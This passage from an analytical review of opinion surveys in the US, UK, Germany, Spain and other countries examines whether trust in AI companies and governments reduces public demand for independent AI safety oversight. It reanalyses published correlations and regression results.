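However, the habit of agreeing weakens the minimum of 42%. If only 10 of the 86 points of support came from people who would agree to any rule, and all of them trusted AI leaders, there could be no one who both trusts the leaders and has a considered wish for standards. A question that makes people choose between two attractive things avoids this problem. Quinnipiac also asked whether safety or staying at the forefront of innovation mattered more, and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could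 Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% chose safety and 14% innovation. At least 5 of the 24 points of trust in AI leaders must therefore come from people who chose safety, which is about a fifth of those who trust the leaders.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives another sign that people support proposals easily. In its survey, 69% supported a bill that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 64% among a randomly chosen part of the sample who read that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent. Among Republicans, naming him lowered support from 59% to 48%. Most Republicans who weren't told about Sanders supported the bill after reading a short description, although taking half of an industry's stock is far more drastic than inspecting its products. Few people yet connect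 independent AI evaluation with a party or a politician, but its support could fall in the same way if they come to.

Near-universal support also hides differences in strength. In Verasight's poll, 53% strongly supported independent review and 36% supported it less strongly. Two groups could each show 89% support even if 60% of one and 30% of the other felt strongly. For a danger this large, the suppression hypothesis would most plausibly predict that trust in developers turns strong supporters into mild ones. A pollster who publishes only the 89% will miss any such shift.

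These polls also do not show how much people would give up for safety checks. The Quinnipiac respondents accepted slower development in general, but Claims Journal notes that 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China. At least half of the sample must therefore hold both views, and the poll does not show which they would choose if the two conflicted. Britons in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey were clearer about one such choice, with only 38% agreeing that it was important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

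### Distrusting the government and wanting it in charge

Americans want the federal government to have power over AI models, though few have much faith in its judgement. In Verasight's poll, 80% supported letting the government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. When the government and an AI company disagree about safety, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say, while 16% would leave the decision to the company. At the time, the government and Anthropic were in a public dispute over the safety of a new model. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation.

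At least 50 of the 80 percentage points of support for the blocking power must have come from people who did not pick the government as the better judge. Most of them had not followed the dispute, so they do not necessarily distrust the government. The wording also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because a system "found to pose a risk" has already been assessed correctly. People who want the government to stop a dangerous model may be less sure that it can recognise one.

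In an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October 2026, 67% of US adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, while about 80% thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). At least about 47% of adults must belong to both groups, so at least about 70% of those who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI still wanted the government to keep it under human control.

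In Britain, 84% of respondents were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, and 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful tools. At least 73% must have held both views. Critical trust would produce this combination, and so would the model of Aghion and colleagues, in which people want even corrupt officials to restrain businesses they distrust. But people who dislike the current government may simply be thinking of the powers any government should have, or of a regulator that ministers do not run.

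Distrust of companies can also extend to the rules they propose. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought the regulations AI companies had suggested for their industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, and 15% thought they were designed to do both equally. The suspicion is reasonable, since established firms can gain from rules that burden new ones. But a rule that a company favours can still be good, and the polls do not show whether people would reject a good rule after learning that a developer backed it.

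### The RAND study on whom people would trust

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, examined what people want from AI oversight once they agree that it should exist. RAND surveyed 2,000 US adults from its survey panel in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Respondents first rated how important it is for "a responsible entity", such as the US government or a nonprofit, to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human capability. On a ten-point scale, 48% answered 10 and 78% answered 6 or more. The 48% is the better measure of strong demand, because a score of 6 is barely above the middle of the scale and few people would object to an overseer described as responsible.

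The second question was whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents picked one answer from the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose another answer, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, and the US government and private firms each had moderate support.

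Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that a person has considered every candidate and trusts none of them. The survey had no separate "don't know" option, so the totals cannot show which interpretation is right. The difference matters because people without an opinion might accept any competent overseer the government set up, while people who distrust all the candidates might object to each one. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of American and British surveys, gives some support to the second interpretation. It concludes that people support regulation but trust neither technology companies nor governments to carry it out effectively on their own.

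Sargent and colleagues used a regression to estimate how three attitudes, each measured on a ten-point scale, changed the odds that a person would choose a given operator instead of "none of the above". For each attitude, they held the other two and the person's age, sex and income fixed. The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios and leaves out estimates too weak to distinguish from chance. A ratio of 1.23 means each extra point on the scale raises the odds by 23%, and 0.91 means it lowers them by 9%.

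| Most trusted to manage and operate advanced AI | Monitoring AI is important | US leadership in AI is important | Worry about Chinese leadership in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 1.23 | 1.18 | no clear change |
| US government | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Public-private partnership | no clear change | 1.28 | no clear change |
| Private firms | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| No oversight necessary | 0.73 | 1.31 | no clear change |
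| Foreign government | 0.69 | 1.27 | no clear change |

Someone who rates the importance of monitoring at 10 has nearly three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" as an otherwise identical person who rates it at 5. The first person's odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" are about 40% lower. Among people who care about monitoring, then, choosing "none of the above" seems to reflect some distrust of companies. But people who care about American leadership are more likely to pick each of the named answers, which fits the view of Sargent and colleagues that many who chose "none of the above" had not thought much about the subject.

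People who would most trust private firms to run advanced AI care somewhat less about monitoring it, as the suppression hypothesis predicts, while those who would most trust the US government care somewhat more. But the study measured whom people trust most, not how much they trust them, so someone who distrusts companies but distrusts the government more would count as trusting private firms. The direction of influence is also unknown, since people who see little danger in AI may have no reason to monitor it or to keep it out of companies' hands.

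Operating a system is also a different job from overseeing it, and RAND did not ask whom people would trust as an independent overseer. Sargent and colleagues used the question about operation as a stand-in because they thought the public would find it easier to answer than one about how to govern AI. But respondents who chose private firms might still have wanted outside oversight, just as an airline passenger would name the airline as the best operator and want a regulator to inspect its aircraft.

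Companies also rank low in polls that come closer to that question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that Americans most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide how AI develops, with technology companies fourth. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. ITI (2025), a professional body for translators, reports that 58% of respondents in the earlier British survey thought an independent regulator and AI companies should share responsibility for safety.

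Sharing responsibility may be a compromise between expertise and independence. Companies know their models best, and any evaluator needs their cooperation. But a partnership can also give the developer a say over its own inspection, as many existing evaluation agreements do. People who want both independent checks and a partnership to run them may not have noticed that the two can conflict.

Whom people choose also varies with gender, age and income. In the RAND study, men had about 2.6 times women's odds of picking private firms and of picking a public-private partnership, and people with household incomes above $50,000 were more likely than the poorest to choose either kind of partnership. Millennials had nearly eight times Generation Z's odds of choosing private firms. The British survey combined these two generations in its group aged 18 to 44, which was more inclined than older people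 to favour company responsibility.

### Expectations of AI and demand for regulation

In a Quinnipiac poll, 24% of respondents trusted AI leaders, and in an AI Policy Institute poll, 24% preferred company-led standards. The polls used different samples and questions, so the matching figures don't establish that the same people hold both views.

Annenberg's survey links demand for regulation to something close to trust, the effect people expect AI to have on the country over the next ten years. Among people who expected a very negative effect, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and harm and 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. Even the most optimistic group split almost evenly between wanting more regulation and thinking the present amount about right. That group made up only 7% of the sample, or roughly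 90 people, so the 43% could easily be off by ten points.

Whether people think the government has done too little depends much less on how much they use AI than on whether they expect good things from it. In the same survey, 60% of heavy users and 67% of people who had not used AI in the past month said that the government had done too little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated the question with 1,320 adults, most of whom had taken the earlier survey, between 16 June and 19 July. The overall share saying "too little" was 68%, up from 65%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

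People can be optimistic about AI without trusting the companies that make it. They may expect strict regulation, or think the technology will turn out well whoever builds it. Gallup asked about trust in AI itself and found that 30% of people who prefer safety rules trust it, compared with 56% of those who want the fastest possible development.

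## Who wants AI checked: links between trust and support within surveys

Gallup found in 2025 that 56% of people who want the fastest possible AI development trust AI, compared with 30% of those who prefer safety rules. This gap is weaker evidence for the suppression hypothesis than it seems, because it shows how common trust is among people who chose each answer, while the hypothesis is about which answer trusting people choose.

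In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of adults preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed and 11% were unsure. Overall, 31% of adults trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, as did 30% of those who preferred the rules. People who both trusted AI and preferred the rules were therefore 24% of adults (30% of 80%). So about 77% of those who trusted AI (24 of 31 points) wanted to keep the rules, compared with 81% of all other adults (56 of 69 points).

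The 26-point gap has shrunk to 4 points. About 16% of people who trusted AI chose speed, compared with about 6% of others, but most of those who trusted AI still chose the rules. Gallup's question was also about the technology's fairness, not about the companies.

We can learn even less about trust from the survey's broadest question, because 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Even if the other 3% all trusted AI, the correlation between trusting AI and agreeing would be only −0.26. Gallup also asked who should test AI systems for safety before release, and 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. This is close to a direct question about independent oversight, but Vigers and Lall do not break the answers down by trust. To measure how trust relates to demand for oversight, researchers need to ask questions on which people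 disagree, and ask the same people how much they trust the companies.

### Trust and support for slowing or banning AI

Bullock and colleagues used an online survey of 1,099 US adults, taken between May and July 2023, with a sample that closely matched the census. They measured trust in companies by averaging three answers: how much people trusted companies as a part of AI systems, whether they thought the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether they thought the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. They measured trust in government by averaging how much people trusted governments as a part of AI systems, whether they thought governments can enforce AI regulations effectively, and whether they thought governments have the power to regulate AI development. To measure trust in AI itself, they asked about chatbots, large language models,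 robots and game-playing AI. Their measure of perceived risk covered human extinction and harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations.

The survey measured support for slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. It also measured support for banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, average support was 4.79 for slowing development and 4.71 for the bans. The survey did not ask about independent testing.

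Bullock and colleagues ran three regressions for each outcome. Background factors alone, such as age, income, politics and how often people encountered AI, accounted for 8% of the variation in support for slowing and 6% for bans. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 28% and 20%, and also adding perceived risk raised both to 46%. The table gives the simple correlations and the standardised coefficients, with an asterisk marking values too small to distinguish from chance.

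| | Slowing: simple correlation | Slowing: trust model | Slowing: with perceived risk | Bans: simple correlation | Bans: trust model | Bans: with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.05* |
| Trust in government, three questions | −0.05* | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.01* | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in government, one question (separate models) | −0.28 | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
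| Trust in AI | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | not included | 0.49 | 0.64 | not included | 0.59 |

People who trust AI companies are less keen to slow AI down, as the suppression hypothesis predicts. In the trust model, each standard deviation of trust in companies goes with 0.27 × 1.56, or 0.42 points, less support for a slowdown. Someone with the highest possible trust, 2 standard deviations above average, and average scores on everything else would therefore score about 3.95, almost exactly neutral. But people who trust companies also tend to trust AI, and the simple correlation, which includes such differences, would put her at about 3.5, or mild opposition.

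The link with bans is weaker. It was −0.11 in the trust model and disappeared once the researchers added perceived risk. When they replaced the three questions on government with the single question, the link weakened to −0.07, too small to distinguish from chance, even before they added perceived risk.

The interpretation of the smaller coefficients depends on which attitude comes first. If trust in companies makes AI seem less dangerous, as in the shortcut theory, then trust works partly by lowering perceived risk, and −0.27 is the better estimate of its effect on support for slowing. If people distrust companies because they already think AI is dangerous, −0.14 is the better estimate. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies matters mostly through perceived risk, which assumes the first order. However, one of their trust questions is about whether creators can control every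 future version of an AI. Believing that they can is close to believing the AI is safe, so their measure of trust partly measures perceived danger.

One figure in the published results is probably a misprint. In the full model for slowing, trust in government and how often people encounter AI have the same coefficient (0.16) and the same test statistic. The correlations imply a coefficient of about 0.18 for trust in government before adjusting for background factors, so that entry looks right and the one for encountering AI looks like a copying error.

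### Why trust in government changes sign

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government favour regulation. Yet the table's simple correlations for trust in government are all negative or close to zero. People who said they trusted governments were generally less keen to slow or ban AI.

The sign changes because people who trust governments also tend to trust companies. The three-question measure of trust in government correlates at 0.50 with trust in companies, which in turn correlates at −0.41 with support for slowing. The coefficient for trust in government, with trust in companies held fixed, is therefore

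(−0.05 − 0.50 × −0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.50²) = 0.21

This result is already close to the published 0.23. The same calculation gives zero for the single question, which correlates at 0.68 with trust in companies and at −0.28 with support for slowing. The result rises to about 0.11 only when trust in AI is also held fixed. The published figure of 0.09 is lower because the model also includes background factors.

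The negative correlation and the positive coefficient are both valid. The correlation is the right guide for a politician who wants to know whether voters who trust the government will back a slowdown, because those voters tend to trust companies and AI too. The coefficient shows that among people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI, those who trust the government more want slightly more regulation. It would matter to someone hoping to raise trust in government without making the companies more popular.

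The two questions about power account for most of the strength of the three-question result. The published figures imply that together they correlate at about 0.07 with support for slowing and at only about 0.3 with the question that uses the word "trust". Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that the two questions measure how competent people think governments are. In the illustrative formula, they correspond to g, the chance that an overseer catches a problem in time. The finding is better evidence that people want regulation they expect to work than that more trusting people want regulation.

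Separating the two kinds of institutional trust is also hard because few people have very different levels of each. If answers followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 would mean that about 13% of people, or about 140 in this survey, trusted governments more than average and companies less than average. The regression relies heavily on such people to separate the two effects. The wording may also have raised the correlation. The survey asked about governments and companies in the same question, as "parts" of AI systems, so someone with a good general impression of AI could have rated both highly without thinking of governments as regulators.

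### What people mean by trusting the government

*Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI, stresses that trust in AI companies, regulators, experts and the technology itself are not interchangeable. It cites research by Molina and Sundar showing that distrust of humans can sometimes increase trust in AI. Someone who distrusts officials and executives might then welcome a machine in their place, in which case the usual link between trusting institutions and trusting AI would not hold.

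In the United States, trust in government also depends on who is in power. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. Bullock and colleagues ran their survey under a Democratic president, and Pew ran its survey under a Republican one.

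Such a shift can reverse a correlation even if nobody changes their mind about AI. In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep the safety rules. Suppose the parties are the same size, 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans trust the government, and trust doesn't affect anyone's view of the rules. Support for the rules would be 85% among people who trust the government and 82% among those who do not. If the parties swapped their levels of trust after an election, these two figures would also swap. Bullock and colleagues controlled for political outlook, which would remove this effect within one survey. But a pollster who compared simple percentages from 2023 and 2026 might conclude that trust had begun to reduce demand for the rules.

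Support for AI regulation may depend on trust in the body that would make or enforce the rules, rather than on trust in government generally. *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain* (Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,269 Spanish residents from April 2025. Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, their support for regulating AI to prevent social, economic and ethical risks. The average was 6.88, and a third chose 10. Support had no clear link with trust in the Spanish parliament, but it rose by about 0.1 for each extra point of trust, also rated from 0 to 10, in the European Parliament, which helped write the EU's AI Act. Someone with complete trust in the European Parliament would therefore score roughly 1 point higher than an otherwise identical person with none.

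That difference is modest, and the measures again overlap. Miranda Olivares and colleagues dropped trust in the European Commission from their analysis because it was too closely related to trust in the European Parliament. The Spanish survey also did not measure trust in AI companies, so some of the apparent effect of trusting the European Parliament might be due to trust in those companies.

Belief in politicians' competence was linked to support for AI regulation differently in Spain than in the American survey. Spaniards who thought their politicians competent were, if anything, less supportive of regulating AI, although that link was too weak to rule out chance. Each extra point on the seven-point competence scale was also associated with about 21% higher odds of being neutral rather than supportive. Miranda Olivares and colleagues suggest that such people may feel existing institutions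 already work well enough, which in the illustrative formula is a lower h, the chance of harm if a developer is careless. The American questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, while the Spanish ones asked whether politicians are capable in general. Someone who thinks politicians are capable may see no need for new rules, while someone who thinks regulators are powerful may want them to use that power.

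### Voluntary measures and binding rules in Germany

If trust in companies makes people prefer milder checks, surveys need to ask about mild and strict measures separately. König, Wurster and Siewert (2023) did this in *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences*, a survey of 1,025 people in Germany about AI assistants, software that carries out tasks on spoken or written commands. People rated six measures for making the assistants more transparent and six for reducing their energy use. Their answers fell into two groups: soft measures (information, labels and rewards for good conduct) and hard measures (penalties, legal standards and bans). On a five-point scale, average support for transparency measures was 3.9 for soft ones and 3.5 for hard ones. For energy measures, it was 3.8 and 3.6.

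Germans who trusted technology companies more showed more support for soft measures, such as labels and information, but their support for hard measures, such as legal standards and bans, was not clearly different from anyone else's. This only half fits the prediction that trust leads people to prefer milder checks, and it does not fit the idea that distrust creates demand for stricter rules. König and colleagues infer that technology companies may be able to avoid calls for binding rules even when the public does not trust them.

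In the German study, neither trust in the government nor trust in parliament was related to support for hard or soft measures. People who thought the political parties competent to regulate AI supported soft measures more, but not hard ones, even though they expected both to be more effective. Miranda Olivares and colleagues wrongly cite the study as showing that low trust in government leads people to prefer soft rules or none. König and colleagues had predicted this, but rejected the prediction based on their data.

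The comparison with AI safety has limits. Half of the study was about energy use, and concern for the environment and future generations was the strongest predictor of support for regulating it. The researchers submitted their paper in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, when AI assistants mostly meant products like smart speakers. Someone who would accept voluntary energy labels on a smart speaker might not accept voluntary safety measures for a model that could help an attacker break into a hospital network.

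### A German survey without a question about trust

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, fitted a Bayesian network to a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join answers that depend on one another, with a table of probabilities for each answer. Fixing one answer shows how the chances of the others change, so the method could in principle show how trust relates to other attitudes. The researchers used a computer to find the arrows that best fitted the data, repeated the search on 2,000 random resamples, and combined the results.

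However, the survey had no question about trust in companies or government, so the network cannot test the suppression hypothesis. Miranda Olivares and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that trusting people are more likely to accept regulation, but its nearest statement is about accepting AI in public life and comes from its review of earlier research.

The network does point to other influences that studies of trust need to consider. About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. Support was 93% among people who thought the EU's planned rules were not strict enough and 73% among those who thought them too strict. It was 94% among people planning to vote for left-wing parties and 88% among those planning to vote for right-wing ones. It was 92% among people who had recently seen something about AI in the media and 82% among those who had not.

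Fear that AI will become uncontrollable made little difference to support for legal requirements. The network's probabilities imply that about 91% of people who strongly share this fear want such requirements, against about 88% of those who strongly reject it. Yet in the American survey, perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing or banning AI. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this difference. When 90% of people support legal requirements of some kind, fear can't raise support much further, but people who agree on having some law may still disagree sharply about a ban.

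Cremaschi and colleagues also decided in advance which arrows were possible. For example, they did not allow attitudes to AI to influence how people vote. That assumption is sensible, but the direction of the arrows partly reflects such choices, as it did in the structural model of opposition to the Yucca Mountain waste store.

### What one survey can show about suppression

None of these surveys asked the same people both how much they trust AI developers and whether they want independent audits, licences or tests before release. Sargent and colleagues came closest. They found that people who would most trust private firms to run advanced AI care less about monitoring it, a link that was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Of the three results on trust in companies, only this one concerns oversight. The American survey was about slowing and banning AI, and König's was about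 rules for AI assistants.

A general liking for AI could explain much of the link between trust in AI companies and opposition to slowing AI down. In Bullock and colleagues' data, trust in AI correlates at 0.67 with trust in companies and at −0.46 with support for slowing. If attitudes to AI shaped both and nothing else connected them, trust in companies and support for slowing would correlate at 0.67 × −0.46, or −0.31. The actual correlation is −0.41, so attitudes to AI could account for about three-quarters of it. For bans, the same calculation gives −0.25, almost all of the actual −0.26. But the correlations would be the same if trust in companies came first and led people to trust the companies' products.

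Other attitudes might also influence both trust in AI developers and demand for oversight. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI varied with their trust in science, their experience of using chatbots and whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. Someone who favours unrestricted innovation may trust AI companies and oppose a slowdown for that reason alone.

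Demand could also change trust. Suppose a person reads about a dangerous AI capability and decides that development should slow down. She then sees AI companies racing ahead or lobbying against the rules she wants, and stops trusting them. A survey taken afterwards would show low trust and high demand in the same person, as the suppression hypothesis predicts, even though her demand led to her distrust. Bullock and colleagues call for repeated surveys and experiments, which would help separate the two explanations.

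A third factor can also hide a real effect. People with general confidence in institutions may both trust companies and want proper rules, as the idea of critical trust suggests. Suppose that a one-standard-deviation increase in trust in companies lowers demand for oversight by 0.2 standard deviations, that the same increase in confidence in institutions raises it by 0.4, and that the two correlate at 0.5. The two influences cancel out (−0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0), so a survey that did not measure confidence in institutions would find no link between trust in companies and demand for oversight. The absence of a link is therefore weak evidence against the suppression hypothesis, even in a study as broad as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found none in seven countries.

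## Comparisons between countries

Research on public attitudes to AI is concentrated in a few countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that 28% covered the United States, 8% China and 6% India, while only 10% compared countries. Comparing countries is a harder test of the suppression hypothesis because trust varies widely between them. But countries that differ in trust also differ in many other ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of trust.

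### Support for regulation in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg gave the same questionnaire to 14,239 members of online panels in seven countries in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents rated how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The average was 5.59 in China, 5.54 in the UK, 5.40 in the US, 5.30 in Germany, 5.28 in Brazil, 5.07 in South Africa and 4.77 in India.

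Lundgren and Tallberg then used a regression to compare people within the same country, controlling for age, sex, education, income, occupation, political outlook and views of AI. People with high confidence in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher than people with low confidence. For confidence in the national government, the difference was 0.12 points. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The plausible range for technology companies runs from about 0.02 points lower to about 0.29 points higher, so trust in them is unlikely to reduce support on this question by much.

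Perceived risk and knowledge mattered more. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as more of an opportunity. People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, such as which of four companies develops AI, scored 0.26 points higher than the rest.

The simple correlations suggest that controlling for perceived risk hid very little of the effect of trust. Confidence in technology companies has a correlation of −0.37 with perceived risk, but perceived risk has a correlation of only 0.11 with support for regulation. If trust worked only by making AI seem safer, its correlation with support would be about −0.04 (−0.37 × 0.11), but the actual correlation is 0.04.

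In a second analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who scored 5 or more with everyone else. People with high confidence in technology companies had about 30% higher odds of supporting regulation than people with low confidence, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The suppression hypothesis predicts the opposite. The difference may partly reflect some people's habit of giving positive answers, which would raise both confidence and support.

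### Why the American survey gave a different answer

In the American survey by Bullock and colleagues, trust in AI companies correlated at −0.41 with support for slowing AI down. Neither this figure nor the 0.04 includes statistical controls, so differences in controls cannot explain the gap between them.

The wording of the outcome question is the most likely explanation, since people who agree that AI requires some regulation may still disagree about slowing it down. Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI in the American survey, but at only 0.11 with general support for regulation in the seven countries. When worried and unworried people give nearly the same answer, there is little variation for trust to explain. This would also fit König and colleagues' finding that Germans who trusted technology companies were more supportive of soft measures. If trusting people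 think of soft measures when they hear "regulation", they have no reason to oppose it.

The trust questions also differed. The American survey's questions partly measured how dangerous people think AI is. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about "technology companies", a label that covers phone makers and online shops. They also asked about trust at the end, after respondents had compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI.

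A real effect in the United States could also disappear in an average of seven countries. Suppose that Americans who trust technology companies score 0.3 points lower on support for regulation than those who do not, while in the other six countries trusting people score 0.2 points higher. With equal samples, the average difference would be

(−0.3 + 6 × 0.2) ÷ 7 = 0.13

This matches the published figure. Lundgren and Tallberg report the regression for all seven countries together, so their study cannot rule out such a split.

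Finally, the American survey took place in mid-2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the seven-country survey took place two and a half years later. People who had only just heard of large language models might have judged a slowdown mostly by their impression of the companies. Asking the same people both outcome questions would show how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from time.

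### Choosing between kinds of regulation

The nine pairs of proposals formed a conjoint experiment, with three pairs each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals varied in three ways: whether their purpose was to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether the rules came from government authorities or technology firms, and whether they applied at the national or the international level. The introduction defined rules from firms as private self-regulation.

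Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals aimed at it 12.5 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. They preferred government rules to self-regulation by 2.9 points, and international rules to national ones by the same margin. They also chose whichever proposal appeared first 55.8% of the time, so the order on the screen influenced their choices about four times as much as who made the rules. This order effect does not distort the results, because Lundgren and Tallberg balanced the features between the two positions, but it suggests that many respondents had no firm view about who should regulate AI.

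People with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies. People with more confidence in technology companies had a weaker preference, though they still slightly favoured government rules. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the evidence is tentative, but it is the closest their study comes to supporting the suppression hypothesis. Trust in companies seems to move people towards self-regulation, a check that the developer controls, without making them less likely to say that AI needs regulation.

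The answers for the three settings suggest that few respondents were thinking about independence. They preferred government rules by 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 points in warfare, but had no clear preference in the workplace. They therefore leaned towards government where the state itself uses the AI, and were most open to self-regulation where private firms usually use it. Demand for independent oversight should produce the opposite pattern. Respondents may have been considering who has the right to decide about war or crime, or who understands the job. The experiment did not offer a body separate from both government and industry, so it cannot show how many would have chosen one.

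### Trust in regulators around the world

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of nearly 32,000 people in 25 countries, conducted in the first half of 2025. Respondents said how much they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% had some or a lot of trust and 32% had little or none. Trust was highest in India, at 89%, and lowest in Greece, at 22%.

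These answers reflect people's views of AI and of the governing party as well as their opinion of regulators. In 19 countries, people who were excited about AI were more likely than those who were concerned to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of excited people did, compared with 16% of concerned people. In most countries, supporters of the governing party were also more trusting than other people.

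Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a second measure, from an Ipsos poll that asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025 whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54% did, with national figures ranging from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore.

Country figures for trust in companies are harder to obtain, because Lundgren and Tallberg publish them as charts showing the spread of answers. They note that people generally had more confidence in technology companies than in their government, especially in India and South Africa. Instead of trust in companies, the table below shows how much having firms rather than government write the rules affected people's choices, in percentage points. This preference is only a rough guide to trust, since someone might choose firms because she trusts the government even less. The first column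 comes from Pew, the second from Ipsos and the rest from Lundgren and Tallberg. An asterisk marks an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI effectively | Trust government to regulate AI responsibly | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Effect of firms instead of government | Effect of safety instead of innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
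| India | 89% | 65% | 4.77 | −1.6* | +3.0* |
| Germany | 70% | 49% | 5.30 | −5.7 | +21.0 |
| South Africa | 64% | 55% | 5.07 | +3.0* | +14.2 |
| UK | 57% | 39% | 5.54 | −5.2 | +22.2 |
| US | 44% | 31% | 5.40 | −2.8 | +16.8 |
| Brazil | 36% | 48% | 5.28 | +2.6 | +9.3 |
| China | not polled | not in the chart | 5.59 | −10.5 | +1.3* |

The first two columns report answers to nearly the same question, yet they differ by about 20 points in Germany and the UK. Brazilians are the least trusting of the six nationalities in one poll but more trusting than Britons and Americans in the other. Small differences between countries in such figures therefore mean very little.

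### Whether trusting countries want fewer checks

The table appears to support the suppression hypothesis. Across the six countries with figures for both, support for regulation has a correlation of −0.90 with the Ipsos measure of trust and −0.70 with the Pew measure. Indians trust their government the most and are the least convinced that AI requires regulation.

Much of this depends on India. Without it, the correlation with the Pew measure weakens to −0.23, though the correlation with the Ipsos measure is still −0.79. India's score is also hard to interpret. In India, 53% of respondents failed a test of whether they were reading the questions, compared with 29% in South Africa. India's sample was also younger than Britain's, and support for regulation rises with age. When Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for such differences, the gap between India and the UK shrank from 0.77 points to 0.57.

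Germans are among the most trusting people in the Pew survey, yet they put safety ahead of innovation by 21 points and prefer government rules to self-regulation. They may trust their country because they expect it to impose rules, which would explain why high trust accompanies high demand for oversight. In Brazil, where only 36% of people trust their country in the Pew survey, respondents slightly preferred firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private regulators where the state is poorly equipped to govern complex technology. In the illustrative formula, such people assign a low g to a government overseer. The model of Aghion and colleagues predicts instead that people who distrust both officials and businesses will still want state control.

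The surveys also suggest that trust affects whom people want as an overseer. In the Pew survey, 79% of Nigerians trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 79% trusted China, but only 46% trusted Nigeria. Americans trusted the European Union (43%) about as much as their own country (44%). South Africans trusted their own country more than any of the three foreign powers, but they still had the strongest preference for international rules in the conjoint experiment (7 points). Indians preferred international rules by 5.4 points despite their unusually high trust in India. Evidently, people can trust a national regulator and also want an international one.

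Many people want several overseers at once. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study partly funded by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 76% expected international laws on AI, 69% expected regulation by national governments and 71% expected government and industry to regulate it together. At least 40% must therefore have wanted both national regulation and a role for industry. A conjoint experiment can make these options look more opposed than the public thinks they are.

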